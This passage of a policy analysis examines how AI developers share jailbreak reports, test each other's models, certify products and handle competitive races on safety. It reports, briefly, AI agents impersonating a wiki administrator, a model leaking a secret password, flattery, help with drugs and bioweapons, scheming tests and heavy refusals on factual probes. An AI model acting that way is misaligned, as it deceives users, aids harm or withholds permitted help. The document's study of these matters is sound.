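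The Frontier Model Forum reports that the exchange works. Even before the agreement, the Forum had sent researchers at other firms jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on hostile users. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance for *dual-use* questions, which a student and a terrorist might both ask. In May, the Forum wrote that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

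Neither document gives the number of reports, how quickly they arrived or how many led to a fix. If members shared 60 reports in the year, for example, each of the six might have sent ten, or one might have sent 55 while the others mostly free rode. Members warned two days after an attack was discovered could stop it while it was spreading, but after two months they could do little more than learn from it. The Forum could publish figures like these without identifying any company or revealing any jailbreaks. It could also publish how often an attack worked before and after the warning, which would be the most direct evidence of whether sharing makes models safer.

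### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A company can also let a rival look for weaknesses in its models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would normally have blocked the tests.

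OpenAI tested four kinds of behaviour, including whether a model would follow its operator's instructions over a user's. For this, testers gave the model a secret password and then tried to trick it into revealing the password, for example in a poem. The Claude models did very well overall, but in one case Opus 4 correctly identified a trick, reasoned that it should return a blank answer, and then explained this in a reply that contained the password.

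The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although some of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and invented more facts. Refusing that often limits the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. o3 and Sonnet 4 were the least likely to scheme, or use deception to pursue a hidden aim.

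Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models also produced mixed results. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most reliably, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Since o4-mini had resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks well, a company that ran only its own tests could have thought the model safer than it was. This is the best argument for letting a rival test a model, because its researchers think of different questions. Anthropic also tested for whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which OpenAI found useful because these tests went beyond the situations it usually prioritised.

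The scores don't reliably show which company's models were safer. OpenAI's staff had developed some of the attacks against their own models and then reused them on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

There is little clear evidence that either company changed anything because of the exercise. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in early August, was less prone to flattery, invented facts and misuse. But it also said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched research it had already prioritized, so it would probably have made these improvements anyway. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic work on Claude's refusals, though this doesn't show that Anthropic did. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release.

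Shortly after the tests, according to Briefly, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use. But early in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other again, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that September. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, adds that each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

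OpenAI and Anthropic planned to test each other's AI but abandoned the deal at the contract stage, for reasons that are still unclear. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two plausible reasons. A tester can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy, and a rival's written warning could become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who had floated a similar scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". The threat of a lawsuit might therefore make a company less willing to let a rival test its model, though it would also make the company take the results more seriously.

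OpenAI was still working with its competitors on safety that September. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That contact had not led to a published second round of tests.

### Why firms share some things readily

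Developers cooperate most easily when sharing information protects their income. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information in April 2026 about rivals that copied their models. These rivals use *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. American developers blame Chinese companies in particular, whose cheaper models threaten their prices. The Forum also coordinates this work.

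Sharing information helps because a company copying AI models can spread its questions across several developers. Suppose it opens 3,000 accounts, 1,000 with each of three developers. Each developer alone sees only some busy customers with varied questions. If the developers compare notes, they may find that the accounts share payment cards and send questions in the same order. If copying costs each developer $100 million a year in lost sales and cooperation prevents a fifth of that, each saves $20 million a year for perhaps $1 million of staff time. Safety is another reason to cooperate, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the savings alone would give the developers good reason to do so.

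The sums are very different for a dangerous capability. Suppose company A finds that its unreleased model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A warning would prompt the other five members to check their own models, and might prevent $100 million of harm on average, only $2 million of which would fall on A. But the warning would also reveal how capable A's next model is. If officials responded with questions that delayed the release by two weeks, at $5 million a day, A would lose $70 million. A therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet, even though the warning would prevent more harm than it would cost.

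Company A may still send the warning. Its staff may care about the harm, its safety framework may require disclosure, and the finding becomes less sensitive once the model is on sale. But by then, other companies may have released models with the same ability.

Companies can share jailbreaks more easily than information about capabilities, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models and a report needn't reveal much about the reporting company's own. If each of the six members finds ten different jailbreaks and shares them, each receives 50 from the others. A member that shares nothing also receives 50, but in a group of six the others will probably notice. The Forum's progress update fits this pattern, since the exchanges it describes mostly concern weaknesses, jailbreaks and safety procedures. It reports that members also shared information on dangerous capabilities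 but gives no examples.

### Where the chain breaks

A warning can arrive too late to prevent much of the misuse. Suppose a jailbreak works on six companies' models, 20 people a day use it against each, and every company needs a week to fix it. If the company that finds the jailbreak tells the others at once, people will misuse the six models 840 times. If it fixes its own model but waits 60 days to tell the others, the total will be 6,840. The company may have legitimate reasons to wait, such as making sure its fix works before more people learn of the jailbreak. The Forum warns that short deadlines for official incident reports can make the reports unreliable, because companies need time to find the cause. But other developers can start checking their own models before anyone knows the cause.

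One case of late disclosure involves OpenAI's agents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how they took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. On 26 May 2026, some began to pose as one of the site's administrators, using a nearly identical name with one Cyrillic letter. The public learned of this only around the start of September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. With an early warning, other developers would have known to check whether their own agents were leaving messages on outside websites. OpenAI may have warned the Forum's members privately, but outsiders cannot check.

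Vague thresholds let a company receive good information and still decide that it doesn't count. Suppose a safety framework forbids releasing a model that gives "significant" help to an amateur trying to make a pathogen. In a trial, 20% of amateurs complete the key steps without the model and 30% complete them with it. A manager who wants to release the model can call the ten-point increase insignificant. If the framework had set the limit at five points before the trial, the manager would have had to change a published rule to release the model.

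The same problem affects incident reports. The Forum warns that if the definition of an incident is vague, each company will interpret it differently, and nobody will be able to compare their records. A company that reports 50 incidents may be more honest than one that reports five. But a definition that covers every false alarm would make the serious cases hard to find, so the Forum recommends tying reports to specific kinds of harm.

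A company's safety staff may lack the power to stop a release even when they understand a danger, or lack the time to look for one. A jailbreak report from another company is of little use if nobody has time to try the jailbreak on the new model. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Days later, the company launched GPT-4.1 before publishing the model's safety report.

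The flattering ChatGPT update followed later that month. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when test and trial results looked good.

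## How the calculation differs for startups

A startup with fifteen employees may have nobody whose job is safety, whereas OpenAI still had people to run safety tests even when it reportedly cut the time for them. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to a coalition of technology investors, said of large companies' safety teams, "People have PhDs in this, and early-stage companies don't have that" (Fortune, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use*, 2023). A startup also has less of a reputation to protect. But it may depend on a few large customers, any of which can require safety work as a condition of buying.

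### What a startup can control

A few startups train their own large models, including Mistral AI, which signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. These startups face the same choices about training, testing and release as the largest developers, but with less money. Many more startups pay for access to another company's model and build a product on it, such as a chatbot for travel agencies. They depend on the provider for much of their products' safety. Tsoy points out that the provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model.

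| Safety practice | Startup that trains its own model | Startup that builds on a provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data and rewards | Controls it | Controls only any extra training it adds |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Has to do it or pay for it | Relies mostly on the provider |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | Has to do it | Leaves it to the provider |
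| Limiting what the product can do | Controls it in its own products | Controls it |
| Testing for mistakes in the product's own field | Does it for its own products | Has to do it |
| Watching for misuse | Can watch everyone who uses the model through its service | Can watch its own customers |

Suppose a startup sells an AI agent that pays invoices. The startup can't retrain the provider's model to spot fraud better, but it can require an employee to approve payments above $500, check account numbers against a list of known suppliers and keep a record of every payment. These safeguards may prevent more losses than a slightly better model would. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from frontier models, so they offer little guidance on such safeguards.

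A startup can also download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own computers. It can then retrain the model for its own field, but it can remove the safeguards too, and no provider will see what the startup's customers do with the model.

### A fixed cost and a small income

Some safety work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a safety engineer, an outside test and an audit together cost $300,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $3 million in sales, but 0.01% for one with $3 billion.

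The work can still pay for itself. If a firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer, it needs $500,000 in new sales to recover the $300,000. That is an increase of less than 0.02% for the large firm and 17% for the startup. But a single bank might spend $500,000 a year with the startup, so the startup's decision may depend on one contract.

Suppose the safety work would raise a startup's chance of winning a $2 million contract from 20% to 50%. The average gain is 30% of $1.2 million, or $360,000, so the work is worth doing. For a $1 million contract, the average gain is only $180,000, so it isn't worth doing. Even the larger contract may not help a startup with little cash, because it has to pay for the work months before the customer decides.

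The gap between large and small firms is narrower than these percentages suggest, because a large developer has more users to monitor and its models can do more things that need testing. But even the simplest product needs someone to write down the risks, run the tests and answer customers' questions.

### Rules from suppliers and customers

Many startups first encounter safety rules in their contract with a model provider. The terms forbid uses such as writing malicious software, and some require precautions. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, required businesses to have a qualified professional review advice that its models gave consumers on subjects such as law or health. A startup must accept the terms or find another model.

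The provider is well placed to enforce some of these rules, because every request passes through its computers and it can cut the startup off. It will notice a product that constantly produces malicious software, but it can't easily tell whether a doctor read the medical advice before a patient did. A startup that dislikes the rules can also switch to a model it runs itself.

Before buying from a startup, a large customer such as a hospital or bank may send a questionnaire about how the company tests its AI, who can see the data and what happens after a mistake. Wagner and Gaurab Bansal, who headed the coalition she advised, argued in Fortune that buyers and investors won't give money to a startup that can't guarantee responsible use. They were promoting a set of safety commitments at the time, so they had reason to stress the rewards.

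Some broader evidence suggests that customers' demands affect small firms. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes 861 responses, mostly from small and medium-sized firms and European organisations. Respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, but also to comply with the law and meet supplier requirements. The survey covered all standards, not just those for AI, and people who answer a survey of standards users presumably find standards more useful than most.

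Questionnaires are also expensive to answer. If 40 customers each send one that takes 15 hours, and staff time costs $100 an hour, the startup spends $60,000 a year on them. A certificate that half of the customers accept instead would save it $30,000.

### What a certificate proves

The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's *management system*, meaning the rules and responsibilities for its AI work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives. A company has to assess its risks, as well as the impact of any AI system that could seriously affect people.

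Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* describes the main stage of an audit, in which auditors interview staff and watch how they work, usually for one to three weeks. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the second and third years, so the startup has to keep paying to maintain it.

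Like ISO 14001 for factories, the standard covers how a company manages its work, so a certified company can still sell a bad product. An auditor may confirm that the invoice startup has a procedure for approving new powers for its agent, but never test whether the agent can be tricked into paying a fraudster. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the certificates held by AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM don't guarantee that Claude can't be misused or that ChatGPT is always accurate. She argues that a certificate still gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI.

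*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the European standards that give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, though a certified company will have done much of the necessary work. European standards bodies published their first standard for the Act in July 2026, for providers of high-risk systems. Companies that follow it will get the presumption once the European Commission formally recognises the standard. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards. Large companies can afford the duplicated work, but small vendors may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

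Good figures on adoption are scarce. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, calls the evidence "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. The ISO Survey, the main international count of certificates, first covered ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The survey found more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, about 2.95 million of them for three older standards on quality, the environment and workplace safety. That leaves roughly 330,000 for all the other standards, so the number for AI must be lower, and probably much lower. A total for AI would not show how many startups had been able to afford a certificate.

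AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is closer to a test of the product. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says certification requires quarterly attacks on the agent by testers and a yearly review of the company's legal, technical and operational controls. In June 2026 the Alliance began letting certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A bank can check the registry before sending a company a questionnaire.

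Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accountants and auditors, announced in May 2026 that it was the first company in its field to obtain certification to the AIUC-1 standard. Schellman, which carried out the audit, says a consortium of more than 60 security leaders developed the standard. The announcement shows that a specialised firm thinks certification will impress buyers, but not whether certification has led to any sales.

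The security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns that AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified an unsafe agent, because they would have to pay the claims.

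Their reply is strongest for accidents that the insurance covers. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring an agent with a fault that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million claim. AIUC would lose $50,000 on average, so it should insist on a repair. If the fault instead harms people whose losses the policy excludes, AIUC keeps the full $50,000.

### Tests that cost nothing

A startup can do some safety work without paying for a certificate. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, has published 1,200 sample prompts that anyone can try on a chatbot. Writing that many would take an employee 200 hours at ten minutes each, or $20,000 at $100 an hour. Britain's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, its software for running tests, for free, and the US agency NIST does the same with its risk framework.

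A startup that uses these tools still has to do the safety work specific to its product. AILuminate's prompts can show whether a chatbot for pharmacists will explain how to make a bomb, but not whether it confuses two drugs with similar names. To test for that, the startup needs a pharmacist to write questions and check the answers. Customers also give less weight to results from free tools, because a startup that grades itself can leave out a bad result.

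### What investors promised in 2023

Investors could require safety practices as a condition of funding. They usually own stakes in many startups, so they can also spread the cost of those practices. For example, a venture capital firm that pays $150,000 for a set of tests and policies and shares it with 30 startups spends $5,000 per startup.

Responsible Innovation Labs, the coalition that Wagner advised and Bansal headed, tried to turn this into common practice. It wrote in its *Overview* of the project that no existing AI initiative was "adequately focused on - or adopted by - startups". It planned a guide for startups and their investors that would also serve as an "accountability mechanism", and launched the result in San Francisco on 14 November 2023 alongside Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal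 backing*, Raimondo wanted safety commitments "throughout the ecosystem", not only from the biggest companies.

Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reports that 35 investors signed, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Bain Capital and Mayfield. There were five commitments:

- Get the whole organisation to support responsible AI.
- Be open about how the company builds its AI systems.
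- Forecast their risks and benefits.
- Audit and test products for safety.
- Keep improving them.

The accompanying protocol explained how to do each of these, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*.

The commitments seem to have had little visible effect. Responsible Innovation Labs published a guide to elections for startups in April 2024, advice on the results of the American election that December, and later an essay on growth. In *A better way to build*, Jama Adams of the coalition describes its work as helping startups "build — and win" through "norms, incentives, and behaviors". The coalition doesn't appear to have published how many startups followed the protocol, or whether any investor turned down a startup that refused. Some investors may have used the protocol privately, but the accountability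 mechanism is hard for outsiders to find.

Competition between investors is one reason to expect this. Suppose two firms each offer a promising startup $3 million, and one requires safety work that costs $300,000 a year. The founders will probably take the offer without the requirement, unless the other firm brings something else they want. Investors could avoid losing the startup if they all set the same condition, but the 35 signatories were a small part of the venture capital industry. An investor also has the most power over a startup before investing, when there may not yet be a product to test.

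### Whether common standards keep small firms out

The most serious objection to joint standards is that large firms may write them to suit themselves. A standard that costs $300,000 would take a full year's profit from a startup with annual sales of $3 million and a 10% profit margin. The cost would be negligible for a firm a thousand times larger, which might support the standard because it hurts smaller rivals, a tactic that economists call *raising rivals' costs*. Even a voluntary standard can have this effect if, for example, banks refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, because a startup that can't afford the certificate can't sell to them.

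Safety expectations can also help newcomers if they apply mainly to established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a market with one established company and one newcomer. Each trains a model on examples, labeling some with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. More safety labels make the model safer but less useful. A model that is too unsafe damages its company's reputation, so each company uses just enough safety labels to stay within its limit on how unsafe the model can be. The newcomer's limit is looser because regulators and the public watch it less closely.

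In the simplest case, the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety limit at all. The number of examples *N* that the newcomer needs to match the established company's usefulness is then roughly proportional to

$$\left(\sqrt{L}-\sqrt{\tau}\right)^{-2/\nu}$$

*L* is how unsafe a model would be if its developer trained it only to be useful, *τ* is how unsafe the established company's model is allowed to be, and *ν* is how quickly extra data improves a model. Even unlimited data can't make up for the usefulness that the established company gives up for safety, so a newcomer with limited data can overtake it.

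Suppose *L* is 1 and *ν* is 0.34, an estimate for language models that Jagadeesan and colleagues use. If *τ* rises from 0.25 to about 0.56, the difference in brackets falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the newcomer needs about 59 times as much data. So a newcomer has more trouble competing when the public expects less of the established company.

The newcomer's advantage shrinks if it has to be safe too. As the two companies' safety limits get closer, the established company's handicap in usefulness gets smaller. Each time that handicap halves, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data at first, and later about fifteen times as much. If both companies have the same limit, the newcomer can never catch up with a rival that has unlimited data.

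Both arguments imply that identical rules favour large companies, because small firms either can't spread the cost or lose the advantage of laxer expectations. But in the model, newcomers enter the market by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this leads to "a race to the bottom for safety".

The model fits startups that train their own AI systems better than those that buy access to one. It also assumes that all customers choose the most useful system, which isn't true of a bank that rejects uncertified suppliers. Such a bank may also be stricter with an unknown startup than with Microsoft. The looser limit is therefore most plausible for startups that sell to the general public. The model also doesn't cover whether a newcomer survives after it enters the market, when its growing reputation would bring more scrutiny.

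Legislators have tried to protect small firms with size thresholds. California requires only developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model falls under its extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A startup that builds a travel chatbot on someone else's model is far below both thresholds.

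Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A developer with sales of $20 million could release a model that helps people make a pathogen. It makes more sense to reduce the paperwork for small firms than to let them take greater risks. An invoicing startup could file a two-page plan instead of a 60-page one, but any company whose model might help with weapons would have to test for that risk, whatever its size.

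Sharing tests would make safety testing cheaper for startups. If 50 startups use the same model to answer questions about medicines, and a thorough evaluation of its answers costs $200,000, they could pay $4,000 each. The provider could also publish detailed results from its own tests so its customers don't have to repeat them. Each startup would then need to test only what it has added, such as instructions, data and tools.

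## How competition weakens voluntary commitments

Large developers can also gain an advantage by being less careful than their rivals. A company that skips a month of testing may release its model first and win customers who would otherwise have chosen a competitor. If every developer expects the others to do this, they may all skip the tests, even though each would have preferred a slower, safer race.

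For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and competition tied for most severe. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Their estimate fell below 10% if practical precautions were taken. The definition of catastrophe included both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, so the experts may have had very different events in mind.

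### A race between two firms

Suppose developers A and B are about to train their next models. Each can do all the safety work it has promised, or cut some of it to finish sooner. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, after subtracting the average cost of accidents.

| | B keeps full safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full safety | A 48, B 48 | A 10, B 70 |
| A cuts safety | A 70, B 10 | A 32, B 32 |

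If B keeps full safety, A earns $48 billion by doing the same and $70 billion by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A earns $10 billion by keeping it and $32 billion by cutting it. So whatever B does, A earns $22 billion more by cutting safety, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut safety and earn $32 billion each, when they could have earned $48 billion each if both had kept it. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

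A firm that cuts safety gains $22 billion but costs its rival $38 billion, because it takes the rival's customers and raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both firms. Safety work is expensive here because it delays the product, whereas in Tsoy's market it caused no delay and saved the firm money.

Signing a promise doesn't change these numbers unless somebody penalises a breach.

### When the firms meet again

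Developers release new models every few months, so a firm that cuts safety now will soon face the same rival again. Suppose A and B agree to be careful, and each will cut safety in every later round if the other ever does. A firm that breaks the agreement gains $22 billion at once but earns $16 billion less in every later round ($32 billion instead of $48 billion).

Whether that loss deters the firm depends on how much it cares about the future. If it gives the next round a weight of 0.5, the loss in that round counts as $8 billion today, the one after as $4 billion, and so on, which adds up to $16 billion. That isn't enough to stop it from taking the $22 billion. In general, with a weight of *δ*, the firm keeps its promise if

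$$\frac{48}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 70+\frac{32\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of being careful forever, and the right side is the value of cutting safety now and in every later round. The condition simplifies to 38*δ* ≥ 22, so *δ* must be at least 22/38, or about 0.58.

The weight a firm gives the next round depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be another round. A firm that sees a 50% chance that this is the last round that matters can't give the next one a weight above 0.5, so it will cut safety. AI developers might see such a chance if they expect whichever company first automates AI research to stay ahead permanently. If both firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it. Cutting safety in the round before then loses them no future cooperation, so they have no reason to be careful in that round either. The same reasoning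 applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start.

Secrecy also makes the agreement harder to keep. If B takes an extra round to notice that A has cheated, A collects the $22 billion twice, and the weight has to be at least 0.76 for the agreement to hold. Such a delay is realistic, since it took months for the public to learn that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki.

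### A third firm outside the pact

Suppose a third company, C, never signed the pact and always cuts safety. C takes customers from both A and B, but takes more from a careful firm because careful firms release their models later. If C costs a careful firm $10 billion a round and a firm that cuts safety $2 billion, A and B each earn $38 billion when both are careful and $30 billion when both cut safety. A firm that breaks the pact earns $68 billion in that round, so it gains $30 billion and then loses only $8 billion in each later round. For the pact to hold, each firm must now value earnings in the next round at least 30/38, or 0.79, as much as earnings in the current one.

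If C cost careful firms $16 billion more than firms that cut safety, A and B would earn no more by both being careful than by both cutting safety, so their pact would fail no matter how patient they were. They also couldn't threaten to stop cooperating with C, because C never cooperated.

A weak outsider does much less damage. If the difference were only $1 billion, the required weight would rise from 0.58 to 0.61. A partnership can therefore work without every AI company, but it needs those that could quickly take its members' customers. The Paris Call, for example, does not include Google or Meta.

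### How many rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race between *n* teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

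A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* to a project that had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. These balance when

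$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team has less to lose by making its own project dangerous.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams that are as hostile as the model allows (*e* = 1), with *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
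|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know how skilled they are can judge when a risk is worth taking, which makes this knowledge dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. If everyone's skill is public, the leader in the model sets its safety level at its lead over the next team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. When enmity is 1, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. In some cases, however, such as when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

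This is another reason for developers to be wary of telling each other what their unreleased models can do. But secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity. In the model, when five teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. These percentages are not forecasts, since real developers race more than once and the loser of a round usually stays in business.

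### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies five things that make a company more likely to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote it while working at OpenAI.

- It trusts its rivals to be careful too.
- It gains more when everyone is careful.
- It loses less if it is careful and a rival isn't.
- It gains less by cutting safety while its rivals are careful.
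- It loses more when everyone cuts.

Trust alone would not help A and B, because each gains $22 billion by cutting even if it is certain that the other will be careful. But suppose customers avoid a careless firm, so that cutting safety alone pays 40 instead of 70. A should then be careful if it expects B to be careful, since 48 is more than 40, but not if it expects B to cut, since 10 is less than 32. If *p* is the probability that B is careful, A should be careful when

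$$48p+10(1-p) > 40p+32(1-p)$$

which means when *p* is above 73%. If accidents also became so expensive that two careless firms earned only 20 each, 56% would be enough. A partnership that lets developers see each other's safety work can raise *p*, but this helps only once customers, courts or regulators have made cheating less profitable.

Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also race to sell first, don't usually cut safety to the minimum. Regulation and lawsuits make a dangerous drug too expensive. They add that being first may be worth less than developers think, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, the 70 in the table is too high, and the race is less dangerous than it looks.

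In practice, a company's conduct can fall somewhere between being careful and cheating. A developer may do 80% of the safety work it promised, or fall short without noticing, and its rivals then have to decide whether that counts as a breach. If they punish an honest mistake by abandoning safety for good, everyone loses, so some forgiveness can be in their own interest.

### When a promise needs a penalty

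*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines which behaviour spreads when companies copy whoever is doing best. In its model, two developers race through about 100 rounds towards a large prize. A careless developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves faster than a careful one, but it may lose everything in a disaster.

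If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the chance of disaster is above 78%, carelessness fails so often that careful behaviour spreads without intervention. If the chance is below 33%, both developers earn more on average by taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though both developers would be better off if they were careful.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. If one breaks the promise, another developer or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty, but the others stop being careful when they race against it, so it gains no advantage. In the middle range, when punishment was not very effective, promises backed by penalties made careless behaviour rarer than penalties alone did. They also left developers free to take risks when the chance of disaster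 was low. However, when punishing a cheat set the punisher back too much, some developers promised to be careful and cheated. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises must be enforced in some way.

Han and colleagues' definition of a good outcome is too generous to developers, because in their model a careless company that causes a disaster loses its winnings but harms no one else. A 30% chance of disaster might be acceptable for an app that could fail and bankrupt its maker, but not for an AI model that could help cause an epidemic. If their model included harm to the public, companies would need to be careful at much lower levels of risk. They also report that the range in which companies are careful without any penalty disappears as the number of racers grows.

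### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic's safety framework committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. This was the best-known promise of restraint in the industry. Anthropic dropped it in a new version of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic's main argument is close to the example of firm C. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments …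 if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had reasons besides competition. It said in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the models were safe, but passing them didn't prove that the models were dangerous either. More powerful models became available before longer laboratory trials ended. Anthropic also cited slow government action and security requirements that no company could meet alone. It would have faced most of these difficulties even without competitors.

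A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise would probably blame its competitors whether or not they were the real reason. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old rules had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

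They still feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They added that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old promise always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that at first let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly and still keep stronger protection than the rival.

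Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals' are weak make it safer to commit, because the company knows it won't have to be careful alone. They can also spread carelessness. Each company judges its rivals for itself, often with little information about what they do internally. If company A wrongly concludes that company B has weak safeguards and relaxes its own, B may see this and do the same.

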